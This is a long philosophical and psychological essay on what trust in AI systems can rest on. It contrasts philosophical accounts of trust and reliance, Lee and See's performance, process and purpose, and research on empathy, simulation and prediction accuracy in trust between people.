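# What trust in AI systems can rest on: prediction, testing and interpretability compared with trust between people

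## Trust, reliance and the grounds for each

Trust is the attitude of counting on another agent to do something while being open to harm if that agent does not. Philosophers and psychologists have mostly studied it between people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, most philosophers accept talk of trusting a government or a robot only where that trust shares important features with trust in a person. Since the 1970s, engineers have described operators as trusting or not trusting automatic controls, and researchers now apply the word to artificial intelligence (AI) as well.

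Suppose the finance manager of a small firm has to decide whether a colleague may pay suppliers without anyone checking the payments. She has worked with him for three years, has seen him query odd invoices, and knows he hates being rushed. If a supplier emailed late on a Friday with new bank details and asked for quick payment, she thinks he would get suspicious and ring the supplier on the old number. Later she has to decide whether an AI system may do the same job, also unchecked. The vendor reports that it handled 98 per cent of a set of test invoices correctly, but she has little idea what it would do with the Friday email.

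The money is the same in both cases, and so is the missing check. The difference lies in what she has to go on.

### Trusting and merely relying

Trust is an attitude, while trustworthiness is the property of deserving trust, which a person can have without anybody noticing. Trusting behaviour is what people do because of the attitude, such as handing over the payments or taking the advice. Reliance means acting on the expectation that something will behave in a certain way, with no assumption about its motives, so the manager can rely on a clerk, a spam filter or a clock. On a widely shared view that the philosopher Richard Holton set out in 1994, to rely on something happening is to plan around the supposition that it will, and people often do that without being certain.

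An observer who sees only the handover cannot tell whether the manager trusts or merely relies. People's stated trust can also differ from their behaviour, so a questionnaire and a log of decisions can lead to different conclusions about the same person. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which people say they trust an AI system and then do not use it. It also cites a cross-cultural preprint in which participants reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones, yet revised their judgements about equally on the advice of either.

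People can also trust something more or less than it deserves. In *Trust in automation* (2004), a review that much of the later research on machines builds on, Lee and See use "calibration" for the fit between a person's trust and the machine's real capabilities. Too much trust leads to misuse. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, for example, relied on a faulty navigation system while the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Too little trust leads to disuse, as when paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

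To separate trust from reliance, philosophers usually start by considering what response to failure would be fitting, a test Annette Baier proposed in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). People can feel betrayed, or at least let down, by someone they trusted, but only disappointed by someone they merely relied on. Immanuel Kant's habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, they would have been disappointed but not let down, because they were counting on his habits rather than his good will towards them. For Baier, trust differs from mere reliance only in depending on the other person's good will. A shopper who no longer trusts other customers not to poison the food may still buy it, relying on their fear of the security guards.

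A colleague who diverts a payment into his own account betrays the manager. If the AI system sends the money to a fraudster, she will be disappointed, but philosophers dispute whether she could rightly feel betrayed by the system. Betrayal is an imperfect test of trust even among people. When a trusted friend fails by accident, feeling betrayed seems misplaced. Parents sometimes lend a teenager the car, half expecting something to go wrong, because they hope that being trusted will make the child more responsible. If the teenager then dents the bumper, the parents have probably not been betrayed.

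Baier also analysed trust as a relation with three places (A trusts B with some valued thing C) in which B normally has some discretion over how to look after C. In her example, a babysitter who paints the nursery purple because she thinks it would look better has gone beyond what the parents entrusted to her, even if she meant it kindly. A payment clerk has the same sort of discretion, because nobody has written down what to do about every strange email. The manager could reduce his discretion by checking each transfer, but past some point, the more she checks and constrains him, the less she trusts him.

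### What trust adds to reliance

Some theories hold that trust adds nothing to reliance. The sociologist Diego Gambetta wrote in 1988 that when we call someone trustworthy, we implicitly mean that the probability he will do something useful to us, or at least not harmful, is high enough for us to consider cooperating with him. His motives matter only as far as they affect this probability. The philosopher Karen Jones calls such theories "risk-assessment views", and critics complain that they fail to distinguish trusting a clerk from relying on a lock. The economist Oliver Williamson accepted that result, arguing that if trust is only subjective probability, social scientists should drop the word and speak of risk.

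Russell Hardin (2002) adds self-interest as a motive. On his account, trustworthy people want their relationship with us to continue, so they treat our interests as part of their own. That fits a clerk who pays suppliers correctly because he values his standing with the manager. It also fits an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which an employer treats the women on his staff well only because he likes having them around to daydream about. Hardly anyone would call him trustworthy, even though he reliably treats them well.

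Jones at first followed Baier in requiring good will, and added the expectation that the trusted person will be "favorably moved" by the thought that someone is counting on her. She later dropped the good will requirement, because good will leaves out too much if it means friendly feeling and covers any decent motive if it is read more broadly. Her later work keeps the idea of responsiveness, meaning that a trustworthy person treats the fact that someone is counting on her as a reason to act, and may then act from love, duty or conscientiousness. The drawback is that she has to know that someone is counting on her, whereas Baier thought that people constantly trust others who are unaware of it.

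On Katherine Hawley's (2014) account, to trust someone to do something is to believe that she has a commitment to do it and that she will do it, whatever her motives. This explains why a husband who has come to expect dinner every night from a wife who never agreed to make it relies on her, but has no grounds to feel betrayed if she doesn't. Andrew Kirton has since offered a counterexample. An enlisted sailor, struggling in the water after his ship sank, trusted the navy rescuers to ignore their duty to pick up the officers first, since the officers were fairly safe in lifeboats. The rescuers did their duty as they were committed to doing, and the sailor felt betrayed.

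Holton looked for the difference between trust and reliance in the attitude of the person who trusts. She takes what Holton called the participant stance, treating the other as a person responsible for their actions, and is ready to feel betrayed. Hawley replied that the husband can take that stance towards his wife without the dinner becoming a matter of trust. The philosopher Zac Cogley doubts that the stance explains why betrayal feels different from disappointment. He traces the feeling of betrayal to a sense that an important relationship has ruptured, which is absent in mere disappointment.

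None of these accounts has won general agreement. They differ sharply over machines, because Gambetta's condition applies to payment software as readily as to a clerk, while the others require an interest, a responsiveness, a commitment or a responsible party that someone would have to find in the system or in the company behind it. But these more demanding accounts still involve prediction, so whatever else the manager needs before she can trust, she needs grounds for an expectation. Hawley's truster believes that the other *will* do the thing. Baier says that reasonable trust needs good grounds for confidence in the other's good will, or at least no good grounds for expecting the opposite.

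### When relying pays

How strong the expectation has to be depends on the stakes. Write p for the chance that the clerk or the system handles a payment correctly, G for what the manager gains if it does, and L for what she loses if it does not, both measured against checking the payment herself. Relying then has an expected value of

pG − (1 − p)L,

which is above zero exactly when

p > L / (G + L).

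Suppose skipping the check saves her $10 of time and a wrong payment costs $190. In units of ten dollars, G = 1 and L = 19, so she should rely only if p is above 19/20, or 0.95. At p = 0.96 she gains an average of 0.20 units, or $2, per payment; at 0.94 she loses the same amount. The threshold depends only on the ratio of loss to gain. If a wrong payment costs $990, then L = 99 and the threshold rises to 0.99, so the vendor's 98 per cent, which was high enough before, is now too low.

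The rule assumes that the manager weighs losses strictly in proportion to their size. Many people do not, so Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, give each person a threshold of acceptable risk. They also reject a condition in the psychologist Morton Deutsch's 1958 definition of trust, that the loss from failure must exceed the gain from success. In terms of the rule, this condition limits trust to cases where the bar is above one half. They argue that trust comes in degrees and that even small risks require a little of it, although the decision to rely is all or nothing.

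Their larger objection is to accounts of trust that stop at a subjective probability, p. They agree with Williamson that if trust were only a subjective probability, the word would be redundant, but they ask where the probability comes from. An anxious father, for example, wants to know whether his daughter is safe with a boy from her brother's school. He asks his son about the boy's upbringing, character and morals, not about the odds of an assault or the colour of the boy's car. The estimate of risk comes from a set of beliefs about the other person, and without a theory of those beliefs nobody can explain why the boy's morals are relevant and the colour of his car is not.

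The beliefs behind a low estimate also affect what the manager should do about it. If she estimates p at 0.90 for her clerk because he cannot read foreign invoices, she can train him, but if the reason is his gambling debts, training won't help and she wants a second signature. The AI system raises a different problem, because the vendor's 0.98 is an average over the test invoices and she needs p for the payments she will actually hand over, including the Friday email.

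### Three kinds of evidence about a machine

Lee and See's review sorts the evidence an operator can have about a machine into performance, process and purpose. The scheme goes back to a study of couples.

In *Trust in close relationships*, Rempel, Holmes and Zanna (1985) surveyed people in established relationships and divided trust into three components according to what a person believes about a partner. Predictability concerns the partner's specific behaviour, as shown by past experience. Dependability concerns the partner's lasting dispositions, such as honesty. Faith is confidence that the partner will go on caring and responding when the future is uncertain. They measured faith partly by asking whether people feel secure facing unknown new situations with their partner. They expected the components to develop in that order as a relationship matures.

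They defined trust much as Gambetta did, as an expectation tied to the subjective probability that someone assigns to future events. Its three components were beliefs about what the partner does, is like and wants. So a probabilistic definition is compatible with an interest in motives, which can serve as grounds for the probability. Some forty years later, in *A Journey to Understand Trust in Interpersonal Relationships*, Rempel calls the study seriously under-powered and its results preliminary. Data that he collected over two years provide somewhat better evidence that motives are important. Whether trust grew or shrank depended less on how a partner had behaved in a conflict than on whether people credited the partner with good motives even after bad behaviour.

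Bonnie Muir applied the three components to machines. She and Neville Moray had people run a simulated pasteurising plant with automatic controls. Muir and Moray predicted that trust in the plant would grow as it was supposed to in couples, from predictability through dependability to faith. *Revisiting Trust in Machines*, a proposal to repeat the experiment, recounts that the results suggested the reverse order. Later repetitions found neither order, with dependability most important from the start, so the sequence is best left open. The finding about competence seems more robust. Operators rated their trust mainly by how competent the automation seemed to them, and any sign of incompetence lowered their trust, even if it made no difference to the plant's overall performance.

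In 1992 Lee and Moray drew similar distinctions and gave them the names still used today: performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the automation does and has done, including its reliability and ability. Process is how it works, including whether its algorithms suit the situation and can achieve the operator's goals. Purpose is why the designers built it and whether the operator is using it as they intended. The table lists the three beside their counterparts in trust between couples and applies them to the manager's two decisions.

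| Evidence about a machine | Counterpart in couples | The colleague | The AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Predictability | Three years of correct payments | 98 per cent on test invoices |
| Process | Dependability | He is careful and queries what looks odd | How it checks a change of bank details |
| Purpose | Faith | He wants the firm to come to no harm | What its developers built it to do |

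In the bottom row, faith concerns the partner's own motives, while purpose, for Lee and See, is what the machine's designer intended. Any good will therefore belongs to the designer rather than to the machine doing the work. Lee and See expect operators to credit a machine with a purpose only if somebody has told them what that purpose is.

Evidence of one kind can support conclusions about another. An operator may infer something about a controller's mechanism from watching it perform, or guess how it works from knowing what its designers wanted. If these guesses clash with what the operator sees, trust falls. Lee and See say that trust with several bases can be quite stable, while trust with only one is easily broken. They also say that trust is less fragile when it rests on an understanding of motives than when it rests on a record of reliability alone. For this second claim they cite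 the 1985 couples study, which is weak evidence about machines, but the claim is still plausible. After one bad payment, the manager can weigh the error against what she knows of her colleague's care and honesty, whereas if she has only a test score for the AI system, the same error counts against her only reason to trust it.

### The argument

Her trouble with the Friday email suggests a general argument about trust in AI systems:

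1. Trust needs grounded expectations about what the other will do in new situations.
2. With people, those expectations come from empathic modelling, which means imagining someone's situation from their point of view and using one's own mind as the model.
3. People cannot model AI systems that way.
4. So trust in AI systems needs another basis.

The first premise is persuasive because trusted people have to use discretion. People trust one another to look after things when nobody can spell out in advance what that will require. Some cases will be unlike any in a person's record, and the record is evidence about them only if there is a reason to extend it from the old cases to the new. If every payment resembled the last, a good record would be enough, just as Kant's neighbours could set their day by his routine without any insight into his mind.

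The second premise matters more to the argument than its wording suggests. Castelfranchi and Falcone partly support it, since they hold that a truster must have a "theory of the mind" of the other. But they list observation, reasoning, stereotypes and reputation among the possible sources of such a theory. Lee and See point out that people trust engineers they have never met because of the education and regulation behind the role. If strangers can earn trust in these ways, empathic modelling is one of several sources of grounded expectations, and some of the others may also apply to machines. The conclusion could still be true, but trust in AI systems would be less of a special case than the argument suggests.

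People clearly do try to apply social expectations to AI. Everett and colleagues cite evidence that people do this with computers, and they cite a preprint whose participants found it natural to say that they trust an AI but not that they trust the moon. The third premise must therefore mean that these expectations don't yield predictions reliable enough to depend on, which experiments can test.

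If all three premises hold, the manager needs other grounds for trust, and she can look for them in Lee and See's categories of performance, process and purpose. Test results are evidence of performance. Explanations of the system's outputs, or an examination of its internal workings, would be evidence of process. Purpose depends on what the people who built the system intended, and she may be able to understand them as she understands other people.

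## How people predict one another by taking their point of view

The second premise says that people form expectations of one another through empathic modelling. But "empathy" covers several things, and most of them help little with prediction. Suppose an acquaintance called Martin asks Priya to lend him $800 until payday at the end of next month. He looks worried, and as he talks she begins to feel anxious too. She may also feel sorry for him and want things to go well for him. This is sympathy, and she could feel it while staying calm. Or she may try to imagine what payday will be like for him, with the money in his account, the rent due and an awkward conversation ahead if he doesn't pay her back. Only imagining his perspective gives her a way to predict whether he will repay her.

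She may know how Martin feels now because she has caught the feeling from him, but he won't decide what to do about the debt for several weeks. Sympathy may make her want to lend, but it doesn't make him more likely to repay. A loan shark can be very good at predicting what borrowers will do without sharing their worries or caring about them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997), "empathy" in this predictive sense doesn't imply sympathy or benevolence.

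### Simulation step by step

According to simulation theory, people typically work out what others think, want or will decide by recreating those states in their own minds. To predict her opponent's next move, a chess player can imagine sitting on the other side of the board and consider what she would play. The modern theory dates from papers that the philosophers Robert Gordon and Jane Heal published separately in 1986, and Alvin Goldman became one of its most influential defenders.

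To predict Martin, Priya first takes on the beliefs and aims she supposes he will have on payday. Perhaps he will believe that $2,000 has come in, that he owes $1,200 of it in rent, and that she would be annoyed by a delay but would get over it. He will want to keep his flat, replace his broken phone and stay on good terms with her. She sets aside her own beliefs and aims, including her wish to get the money back. She then applies her own decision-making to the beliefs and aims she has taken on. Simulation theorists call this running it "off-line", because she does not act on the imagined decision. Finally, she attributes the decision to Martin. If it is to buy the phone and ask for another month, she expects him to do that.

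Goldman and Gordon disagree about how Priya gets from the imagined decision to a view about Martin. Goldman thinks she has to notice the decision in her own mind, classify it as a decision, and then judge that Martin will make it. Gordon thinks she doesn't need to look inward. She can imagine *being* Martin, much as an actor becomes a character, so that "I" refers to him. To find out what he believes about her patience, she asks, from his position, how patient Priya is. Imagining herself in his situation can give a different result. If Priya hates owing money, she would repay at once in Martin's situation, but he might not.

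Heal limits simulation to thinking in which one mental state gives a reason for the next. Priya can simulate how Martin gets from wanting to stay friends with her to repaying the loan. She can't simulate how a strong sedative would affect his judgement, because the drug doesn't work by giving him reasons. She would need to know something about sedatives to predict that.

Some evidence that people simulate comes from their mistakes. Setting aside one's own mental states takes effort, so the theory predicts that people will often attribute to others what they would think or feel themselves. They do, for example when they assume that others know what they know. Other evidence comes from Huntington's patients who have difficulty both feeling disgust and recognising it in other people's faces, even though their perception and their knowledge about disgust are intact. They can still recognise disgust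 from other visual cues, however, which suggests that people have more than one method.

### Predicting from a theory or from rationality

The main rival account, called the theory-theory, holds that people predict one another using a largely unconscious theory of how minds work. One law of that theory might be that someone who wants an outcome and believes an action will bring it about will, other things being equal, decide to take that action. If Priya knows that Martin wants to keep her friendship and believes that repaying on time will do so, she can infer, without imagining anything, that he will repay. Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols compare the two methods to two ways of predicting how an aeroplane will behave in certain weather. An engineer can calculate the answer from aerodynamics, or build a model and test it. Simulation is like testing a model, except that the predictor's own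 mind already serves as the model.

The phrase "other things being equal" creates a difficulty for the theory-theory. Take the rule that a boy called Jimmy is happy when he finds a dollar. Anyone can think of exceptions, but nobody could list them all in advance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that people may spot such exceptions by putting themselves in Jimmy's place, even when they seem to be just applying a rule. If so, simulation is most useful in situations that a person's record doesn't cover. Priya may know that Martin pays his debts and still realise, when she imagines being him on payday, that a broken phone could keep him from paying this month. A theory-theorist can reply that she is applying further rules that she can't put into words, and examples like these don't settle the matter. Many researchers now think that people both simulate and theorise, but disagree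 about which they rely on more.

Daniel Dennett offered another alternative in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). To take the intentional stance towards something is to treat it as a rational agent. The predictor works out what the agent ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its needs, then expects it to do whatever those beliefs suggest will best satisfy those wants. Priya would ask what it makes sense for Martin to do, rather than what she would do in his place. Dennett would take the stance towards anything whose behaviour it predicts well, including a chess computer. A player can expect the computer to take an undefended queen without knowing its program or imagining what it is like to be a computer.

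The intentional stance therefore requires the mind being predicted to be fairly rational, but not to be like the predictor's. If Martin tends to put off small unpleasant jobs, he may fail to repay even when repaying makes sense. Assuming he is rational would mislead Priya, but she might foresee his failure by simulation if she puts off her own bills in the same way.

### Why the two minds have to be alike

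Dennett also argued that simulation is a form of theorizing. If he pretends to be a suspension bridge in the wind, his prediction of what he will do depends on what he knows about physics. He asked why pretending to have someone else's beliefs should be any different. Heal and Goldman replied that people need a theory to simulate a bridge because they are nothing like bridges. But people are like one another in the relevant ways, so Priya can pretend to have another person's beliefs and see what she herself would think or decide.

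This reply makes the method's success depend on the two people being alike. Let B and D be the beliefs and aims Martin will have on payday, and let g be the way his mind turns beliefs and aims into a decision, so that he will do g(B, D). Priya has to guess his beliefs and aims, and she runs her guesses, B′ and D′, through her own decision-making, f, to get the prediction f(B′, D′). The prediction can be wrong because her guesses are wrong or because f and g differ. More information about Martin's finances would correct the first kind of mistake but not the second, so a perfectly informed Priya could still mispredict a man who weighs things differently from her.

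Frank Jackson objected that anyone who simulates another person must assume that the two of them are similar, and that this assumption is itself a piece of theory. One reply is that the similarity has to exist but nobody has to know about it, just as salt dissolves because of its molecular structure whether or not anyone knows about that structure. That seems right about how simulation works, but Priya wants to know whether she can depend on the result, and for that she needs some reason to think that f and g are close.

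People are usually alike in perception and basic reasoning. Two people who look at the same scene, for example, will almost always see the same thing. Motives and values vary much more. The philosopher Shaun Gallagher argues that someone who projects the results of her own simulation onto another person may understand only herself in that person's situation. Simulation theorists accept that this happens. They think people start by making no adjustment for differences, and adjust only when they notice a relevant one. Someone predicting an acquaintance's vote, for example, may first assume that he will choose the candidate she finds obviously better, then remember things he has said and try to imagine being a voter who would choose the other one.

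Such adjustments can make predictions worse. *Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) cites a 1987 experiment in which married couples predicted each other's preferences. The couples would have done better by assuming that their spouses agreed with them about everything, because husbands and wives tend to have very similar views.

### What empathy contributes to trust

In *Can the Relationship Between Empathy and Trust Explain Our Distrust in AI?*, the philosopher Will Kidder gives this kind of imagining two roles in judging whether someone deserves trust. One is to gather evidence about the other person's motives, which matter on several of the accounts of trust described earlier. Suppose a lender tries to imagine a borrower's attitude towards her. Kidder thinks that, other things being equal, she is more likely to trust the borrower if she finds respect and good will than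 if she can't imagine the attitude and the attempt leaves her cold.

The trusted person's own empathy can also be evidence that he deserves trust. Kidder imagines asking a friend for advice about a career or a relationship. If the friend offers platitudes, or says what would suit himself, there is little reason to trust the advice, however well he means it. If he shows that he understands what the person asking cares about, that is some evidence that his advice will take it into account. Martin could give Priya similar evidence by mentioning, before she does, that she has rent to pay and will want a definite date.

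Kidder does not claim that empathy is the only way to learn about motives or that it is enough for well-judged trust. He points out that a con artist can use empathy to read a victim and can also put on a show of it, and that people empathise more readily with some people than with others. His loan example shows that empathy makes a lender more willing to trust, but a lender who imagines good will in a borrower who has none will be more willing to trust him too. (Kidder also uses the two roles to explain why people distrust AI, an argument that depends on whether they can imagine an AI system's perspective at all.)

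*Empathy and Testimonial Trust* (Olivia Bailey, 2018) examines how empathy affects people's willingness to take someone's word, particularly when members of oppressed groups describe how others treat them. Believing a person on her word means taking her to be honest and competent, where competence includes being able to tell an offensive remark from a harmless one. Bailey argues that empathy provides evidence of competence.

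*How Empathy Promotes Trust* (2017), a post on a Cardiff University blog, gives an example. An acquaintance says it irritates her when colleagues admire her "beautiful accent". At first the listener suspects that she is touchy, since people usually like compliments. Then he imagines being in her position and feels some of the irritation himself. He can't feel it and also think it is completely unjustified, because people generally trust their own emotional reactions. So he concludes that she is at least partly right and that she is a competent judge of such remarks. The next time she objects to something that looks harmless to him, he will be more inclined to believe her.

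Taking another person's point of view can also work against trust. In a second post, *How Empathy Inhibits Trust* (Cardiff University, 2017), Bailey considers a listener who tries to share another person's reaction and fails. To keep believing her, he would have to admit that his imagination is deficient or that his sense of what is cruel or demeaning is unreliable. Both are hard to admit, so he will tend to conclude that her complaint is unfounded. Someone who never tried to imagine her position may find it easier to believe her, because he has no failure of his own to explain.

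Bailey's argument implies that relying on likeness can be unfair as well as inaccurate. People find it hardest to imagine lives very unlike their own, so a listener who relies on empathy to decide whom to believe will tend to believe people like himself. Priya could make the same mistake. If she has never been short of money, she may not see why Martin would repay a cousin before paying his electricity bill, and may think him irresponsible when he does it because he takes personal debts seriously.

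### How accurate people are

Empathy can make people more willing to trust without making their judgements more accurate. The psychologist William Ickes developed a widely used way to measure this accuracy. He and his colleagues filmed two people in conversation. Each then watched the recording alone, stopped it wherever they remembered having a particular thought or feeling, and wrote it down. The partner watched the same recording, paused at the same points, and guessed what the other had been thinking or feeling. Independent raters scored how closely the guesses matched. Strangers typically get about 20 per cent of the possible points, and close friends or spouses 30 to 35 per cent. This suggests that even people who know each other well miss much of what the other is thinking or feeling. But passing thoughts are probably harder to guess than whether someone will repay a loan, so the scores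 are a poor guide to how often Priya would be wrong about Martin.

Eyal and colleagues ran 25 experiments to test whether people judge another person more accurately when they deliberately take that person's perspective. Before running them, the researchers described the tests to 336 online workers. About two thirds predicted that participants told to take the other person's perspective would do better than participants given no such instruction.

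In the first 15 experiments, participants judged strangers from photographs or short videos. They named the emotion in a face or a posture, picked a word for the expression in a pair of eyes, or tried to tell genuine smiles from fake ones and true statements from lies. One group was told to take the other person's perspective, and a control group was not. Across the 1,103 people in the two groups, the perspective-takers were slightly less accurate, by 0.26 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.12 to 0.40). In the first experiment, for example, they identified an average of 17.9 of 24 faces correctly, while the control group identified 19.1. Perspective-takers did worse at spotting fake smiles in one experiment and better in a repetition of it, so the harm was not consistent, but there was no sign of a general benefit.

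The instruction did help with one problem. In four of the experiments, participants also read about a girl who puts her violin in a blue container and leaves the room. Her sister then moves it to a red one. Participants who took the girl's perspective were less likely to expect her to look in the red container, where only they and the sister knew the violin was. Perspective-taking evidently made people rely less on their own knowledge. That improves accuracy when their knowledge misleads them, but not necessarily otherwise.

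These experiments are a weak test of simulation, because a photograph of a stranger's eyes gives the participant hardly any beliefs or aims to adopt. Experiments 16 to 24 are a fairer test, because the participants knew or had met the person they were judging. Romantic partners, or strangers who had just had a short conversation, predicted each other's opinions or how much the other would like various activities, films, jokes or works of art. In one experiment, business students acted out a performance appraisal and then guessed what the other side thought. Among 825 participants, the perspective-takers' ratings were slightly less accurate than other participants' ratings, by 0.16 standard deviations. Two other measures of accuracy showed no reliable difference.

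Knowing the other person seems to matter much more. In Experiment 23, people predicted the opinions of a romantic partner or a stranger. Without any instruction, their predictions had an average correlation with the real answers of 0.33 for partners and 0.07 for strangers, where 1 would be a perfect match in pattern and 0 no relation.

Eyal and colleagues measured what extra, deliberate perspective-taking adds to whatever people already do, and found no reliable benefit. Their experiments do not show that people would predict just as well if they never took anyone's perspective, because control participants were free to do it unprompted, and many apparently did. In the eight early experiments that used a seven-point scale, control participants rated how hard they had tried to adopt the other person's perspective at between 4.1 and 5.4 on average. The experiments also tested how well people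 predict emotions, tastes and opinions, but hardly tested how well they predict what someone will do when another person is counting on them, which is what matters for trust.

### Asking instead

In their last experiment, Eyal and colleagues compared imagining a partner's perspective with asking the partner directly. One member of each of 104 couples predicted how strongly the other would agree with 20 statements, including one about whether they would like to spend a year in London or Paris. Some predictors used whatever strategy they liked. Others first spent five minutes writing about a day in the partner's life as if they were the partner. The rest spent the five minutes asking the partner about all or half of the statements, without using the numerical scale on which they would later make their predictions.

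| What the predictor did first | Exact predictions out of 20 | Correlation with real answers | Exact predictions they thought they had made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used any strategy | 4.9 | 0.50 | 12.6 |
| Imagined the partner's day | 4.0 | 0.39 | 13.5 |
| Asked about the even-numbered statements | 7.4 | 0.65 | 14.5 |
| Asked about the odd-numbered statements | 6.4 | 0.66 | 13.5 |
| Asked about all the statements | 8.6 | 0.81 | 14.8 |

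Asking the other person helped a lot, but imagining their point of view did not. In Experiment 22, which used almost the same list of statements, perspective-takers had got more statements exactly right than the control group, 6.0 against 4.9, but that advantage did not reappear in this last experiment. Its predictors were also poor judges of their own accuracy. On average they thought they had got about 14 statements exactly right when they had got about 6, and those who had asked were not reliably more confident than those who had not.

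People who asked about half of the statements were more accurate than the control group on that half, but not on the rest. This is partly because the researchers had chosen statements whose answers were unrelated. But in general, an answer about one situation helps with another only if the two are connected. The finance manager can ask her colleague what he would do about a late email with new bank details, but she can't ask him about situations that neither of them has thought of.

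Epley and Eyal's later review, *Through a looking glass darkly*, reaches much the same conclusion. It suggests that perspective-taking, or paying closer attention to people's behaviour, is likely to increase accuracy only in very specific circumstances, and that asking people works more widely. Epley and Eyal were two of the three researchers behind the 25 experiments, so their review is not independent confirmation.

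Asking also works only if people answer honestly. A partner has no reason to lie about London or Paris, but a borrower who doesn't intend to repay has a reason to say that he does. People are poor at detecting lies. In 2006 Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined studies in which more than 24,000 people in total tried to tell lies from truths without special equipment or training. They were right 54 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. They correctly identified 61 per cent of the truths but only 47 per cent of the lies. Taking the speaker's point of view doesn't seem to help. In Eyal and colleagues' one experiment on lying, 81 people watched ten short videos in which half of the speakers were lying. The perspective-takers judged 4.8 of them correctly but thought they had got about 7.0 right, while the control group judged 4.9 correctly and thought they had got about 6.4.

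Suppose Priya is 90 per cent sure that Martin means to repay, and then looks him in the eye and asks. If he strikes her as sincere, and she is as good a judge as the average person in Bond and DePaulo's data, her confidence should rise to

(0.90 × 0.61) / (0.90 × 0.61 + 0.10 × 0.53) ≈ 0.91.

If he seems to her to be lying, it should fall only to about 0.88. Most lies in such studies are brief and told by strangers in a laboratory, so Priya may do better with someone she knows. But she would probably learn more by finding out whether Martin repaid the last person who lent him money.

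## Whether trusting a person requires a model of that person

The argument about AI systems starts from a view of trust between people, that they can trust one another because they can imagine what moves each other. This view combines three claims:

1. Trust is warranted only if the truster has a warranted expectation of what the other person will do.
2. In a new situation, such an expectation needs a model of the person's motives.
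3. That model comes from empathy.

Someone could accept the claim about expectations and reject the other two. Even accepting all three leaves open whether an accurate model of a person is enough for trust.

### Trusting without expecting

A couple go away for the weekend and leave their sixteen-year-old daughter, Ella, in charge of the house. She has let them down before, and they think she is about as likely to throw a party as not. They give her the keys anyway, hoping that being trusted will make her more responsible. Philosophers call this therapeutic trust. It looks like a counterexample to the claim that trusting someone requires expecting them to do what they are trusted to do, because Ella's parents have a good reason to trust her but seem to have no good reason to think she will behave.

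The philosopher Victoria McGeer replies that trusting someone can bring about the behaviour hoped for. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks other people's hope can change how someone sees herself, so that she tries to live up to it. Suppose Ella's parents should rely on her only if the chance that she behaves is above 0.7. If they locked away the drinks and rang every evening, she might resent it, and the chance might be 0.6. If they openly trusted her, it might be 0.8. They would then be warranted in expecting her to behave, but only because they had decided to trust her.

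Philip Pettit suggests that this might work because being trusted is a sign of esteem, and people generally want to keep the esteem of others. *The Empathy Gap* (D'Cruz, Kidder and Varshney, 2022) cites some indirect evidence, a study by Slepian and Ames in which people whose faces strangers judged trustworthy behaved more honestly in a game. This seemed to be because of how they expected others to judge them. But those expectations probably build up over a lifetime, so the study offers little evidence of what one weekend of trust would do for Ella.

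Pamela Hieronymi objects that trust of this kind is not full trust. If Ella found out that her parents were only hoping, she could fairly complain that they didn't really trust her. In Hieronymi's view, full trust includes believing that the other person is trustworthy, and the benefits of trusting are no evidence for that belief. A patient in an emergency room may have good reason to want to trust the doctor, because trust will keep her calm, but her calm doesn't make the doctor more skilled.

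McGeer's reply works only if Ella is likely enough to respond. If open trust would raise the chance only to 0.65, her parents might still give her the keys for the sake of the adult she could become, but without the expectation. Whether to call that trust is partly a matter of wording. The claim about expectations is more plausible where the truster needs the thing done, as Priya does when she lends Martin $800 that she will need back.

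### Strangers, surgeons and pilots

A patient may meet her surgeon ten minutes before the operation, and most passengers never see their pilot. Patients and passengers don't know what these people are like, but they know that surgeons and pilots have long records and must be trained and licensed. They also know that a careless surgeon may lose her job and that a pilot who crashes the plane will probably die along with the passengers.

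These grounds cover some new situations as well as familiar ones. An engine failure over the sea may be new to everyone on board, but the pilot has practised for it in a simulator. The outcome depends much more on her skill than on her motives, so the passengers can have a warranted expectation of it without a model of what she wants.

Passengers who count on incentives and penalties assume something about motives, because the fear of dying in a crash only restrains a pilot who wants to live. They can assume this about pilots in general. The assumption is wrong about the rare pilot who wants to die, and no passenger could spot him. So an expectation may depend on some model of what people want, but not necessarily on a model of the particular person.

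Reputation can work in the same way. Suppose a garage owner earns $60 each time a regular customer comes in, and could make an extra $200 once by charging her for a repair he hadn't done. If she would find out and never come back, he would lose the profit on her later visits, so he earns more by being honest if he expects at least four of them. She only has to assume that he wants money and expects to see her again. A tourist whose car breaks down on the way to the airport can't assume the owner expects to see her again, though he may worry about the review she could write.

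People also punish betrayal, even when punishing costs them money. *Trust, risk and betrayal* (Bohnet and Zeckhauser, 2004) describes experiments, surveyed by Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr in 2001, in which an employer offered a high or a low wage and the worker then decided how hard to work. An employer who offered a high wage risked the worker taking it and doing very little. Several studies found that employers would pay for the chance to punish workers who did this. A worker who expects punishment has a reason to work hard even if he cares nothing for his employer, but employers' willingness to punish doesn't show how much harder workers work as a result.

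Such safeguards affect some people's trust more than others'. Bohnet, Herrmann and Zeckhauser found in *The Elasticity of Trust* that people's willingness to trust depended more on the likelihood and cost of betrayal in Switzerland and the United States than in Kuwait, Oman and the United Arab Emirates.

In 1995 Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe published an experiment, now called the trust game, that removes nearly all of these grounds. One player, the sender, receives some money and decides how much of it to send to an anonymous receiver. The experimenter triples whatever she sends, and the receiver decides how much to give back. If she sends $10, the receiver gets $30. He could return $15, which would leave them both better off, or keep everything. They play once and never learn who the other was, so the sender has no record to consult and no way to punish him.

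Senders typically send about half of what they have, according to *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT* (2025), which cites a 2011 meta-analysis by Johnson and Mislin of 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants. If senders expected receivers to care only about money, they would send nothing. *Prior Independent Equilibria and Linear Multi-dimensional Bayesian Games* (2018) reports that receivers returned some of the money on average.

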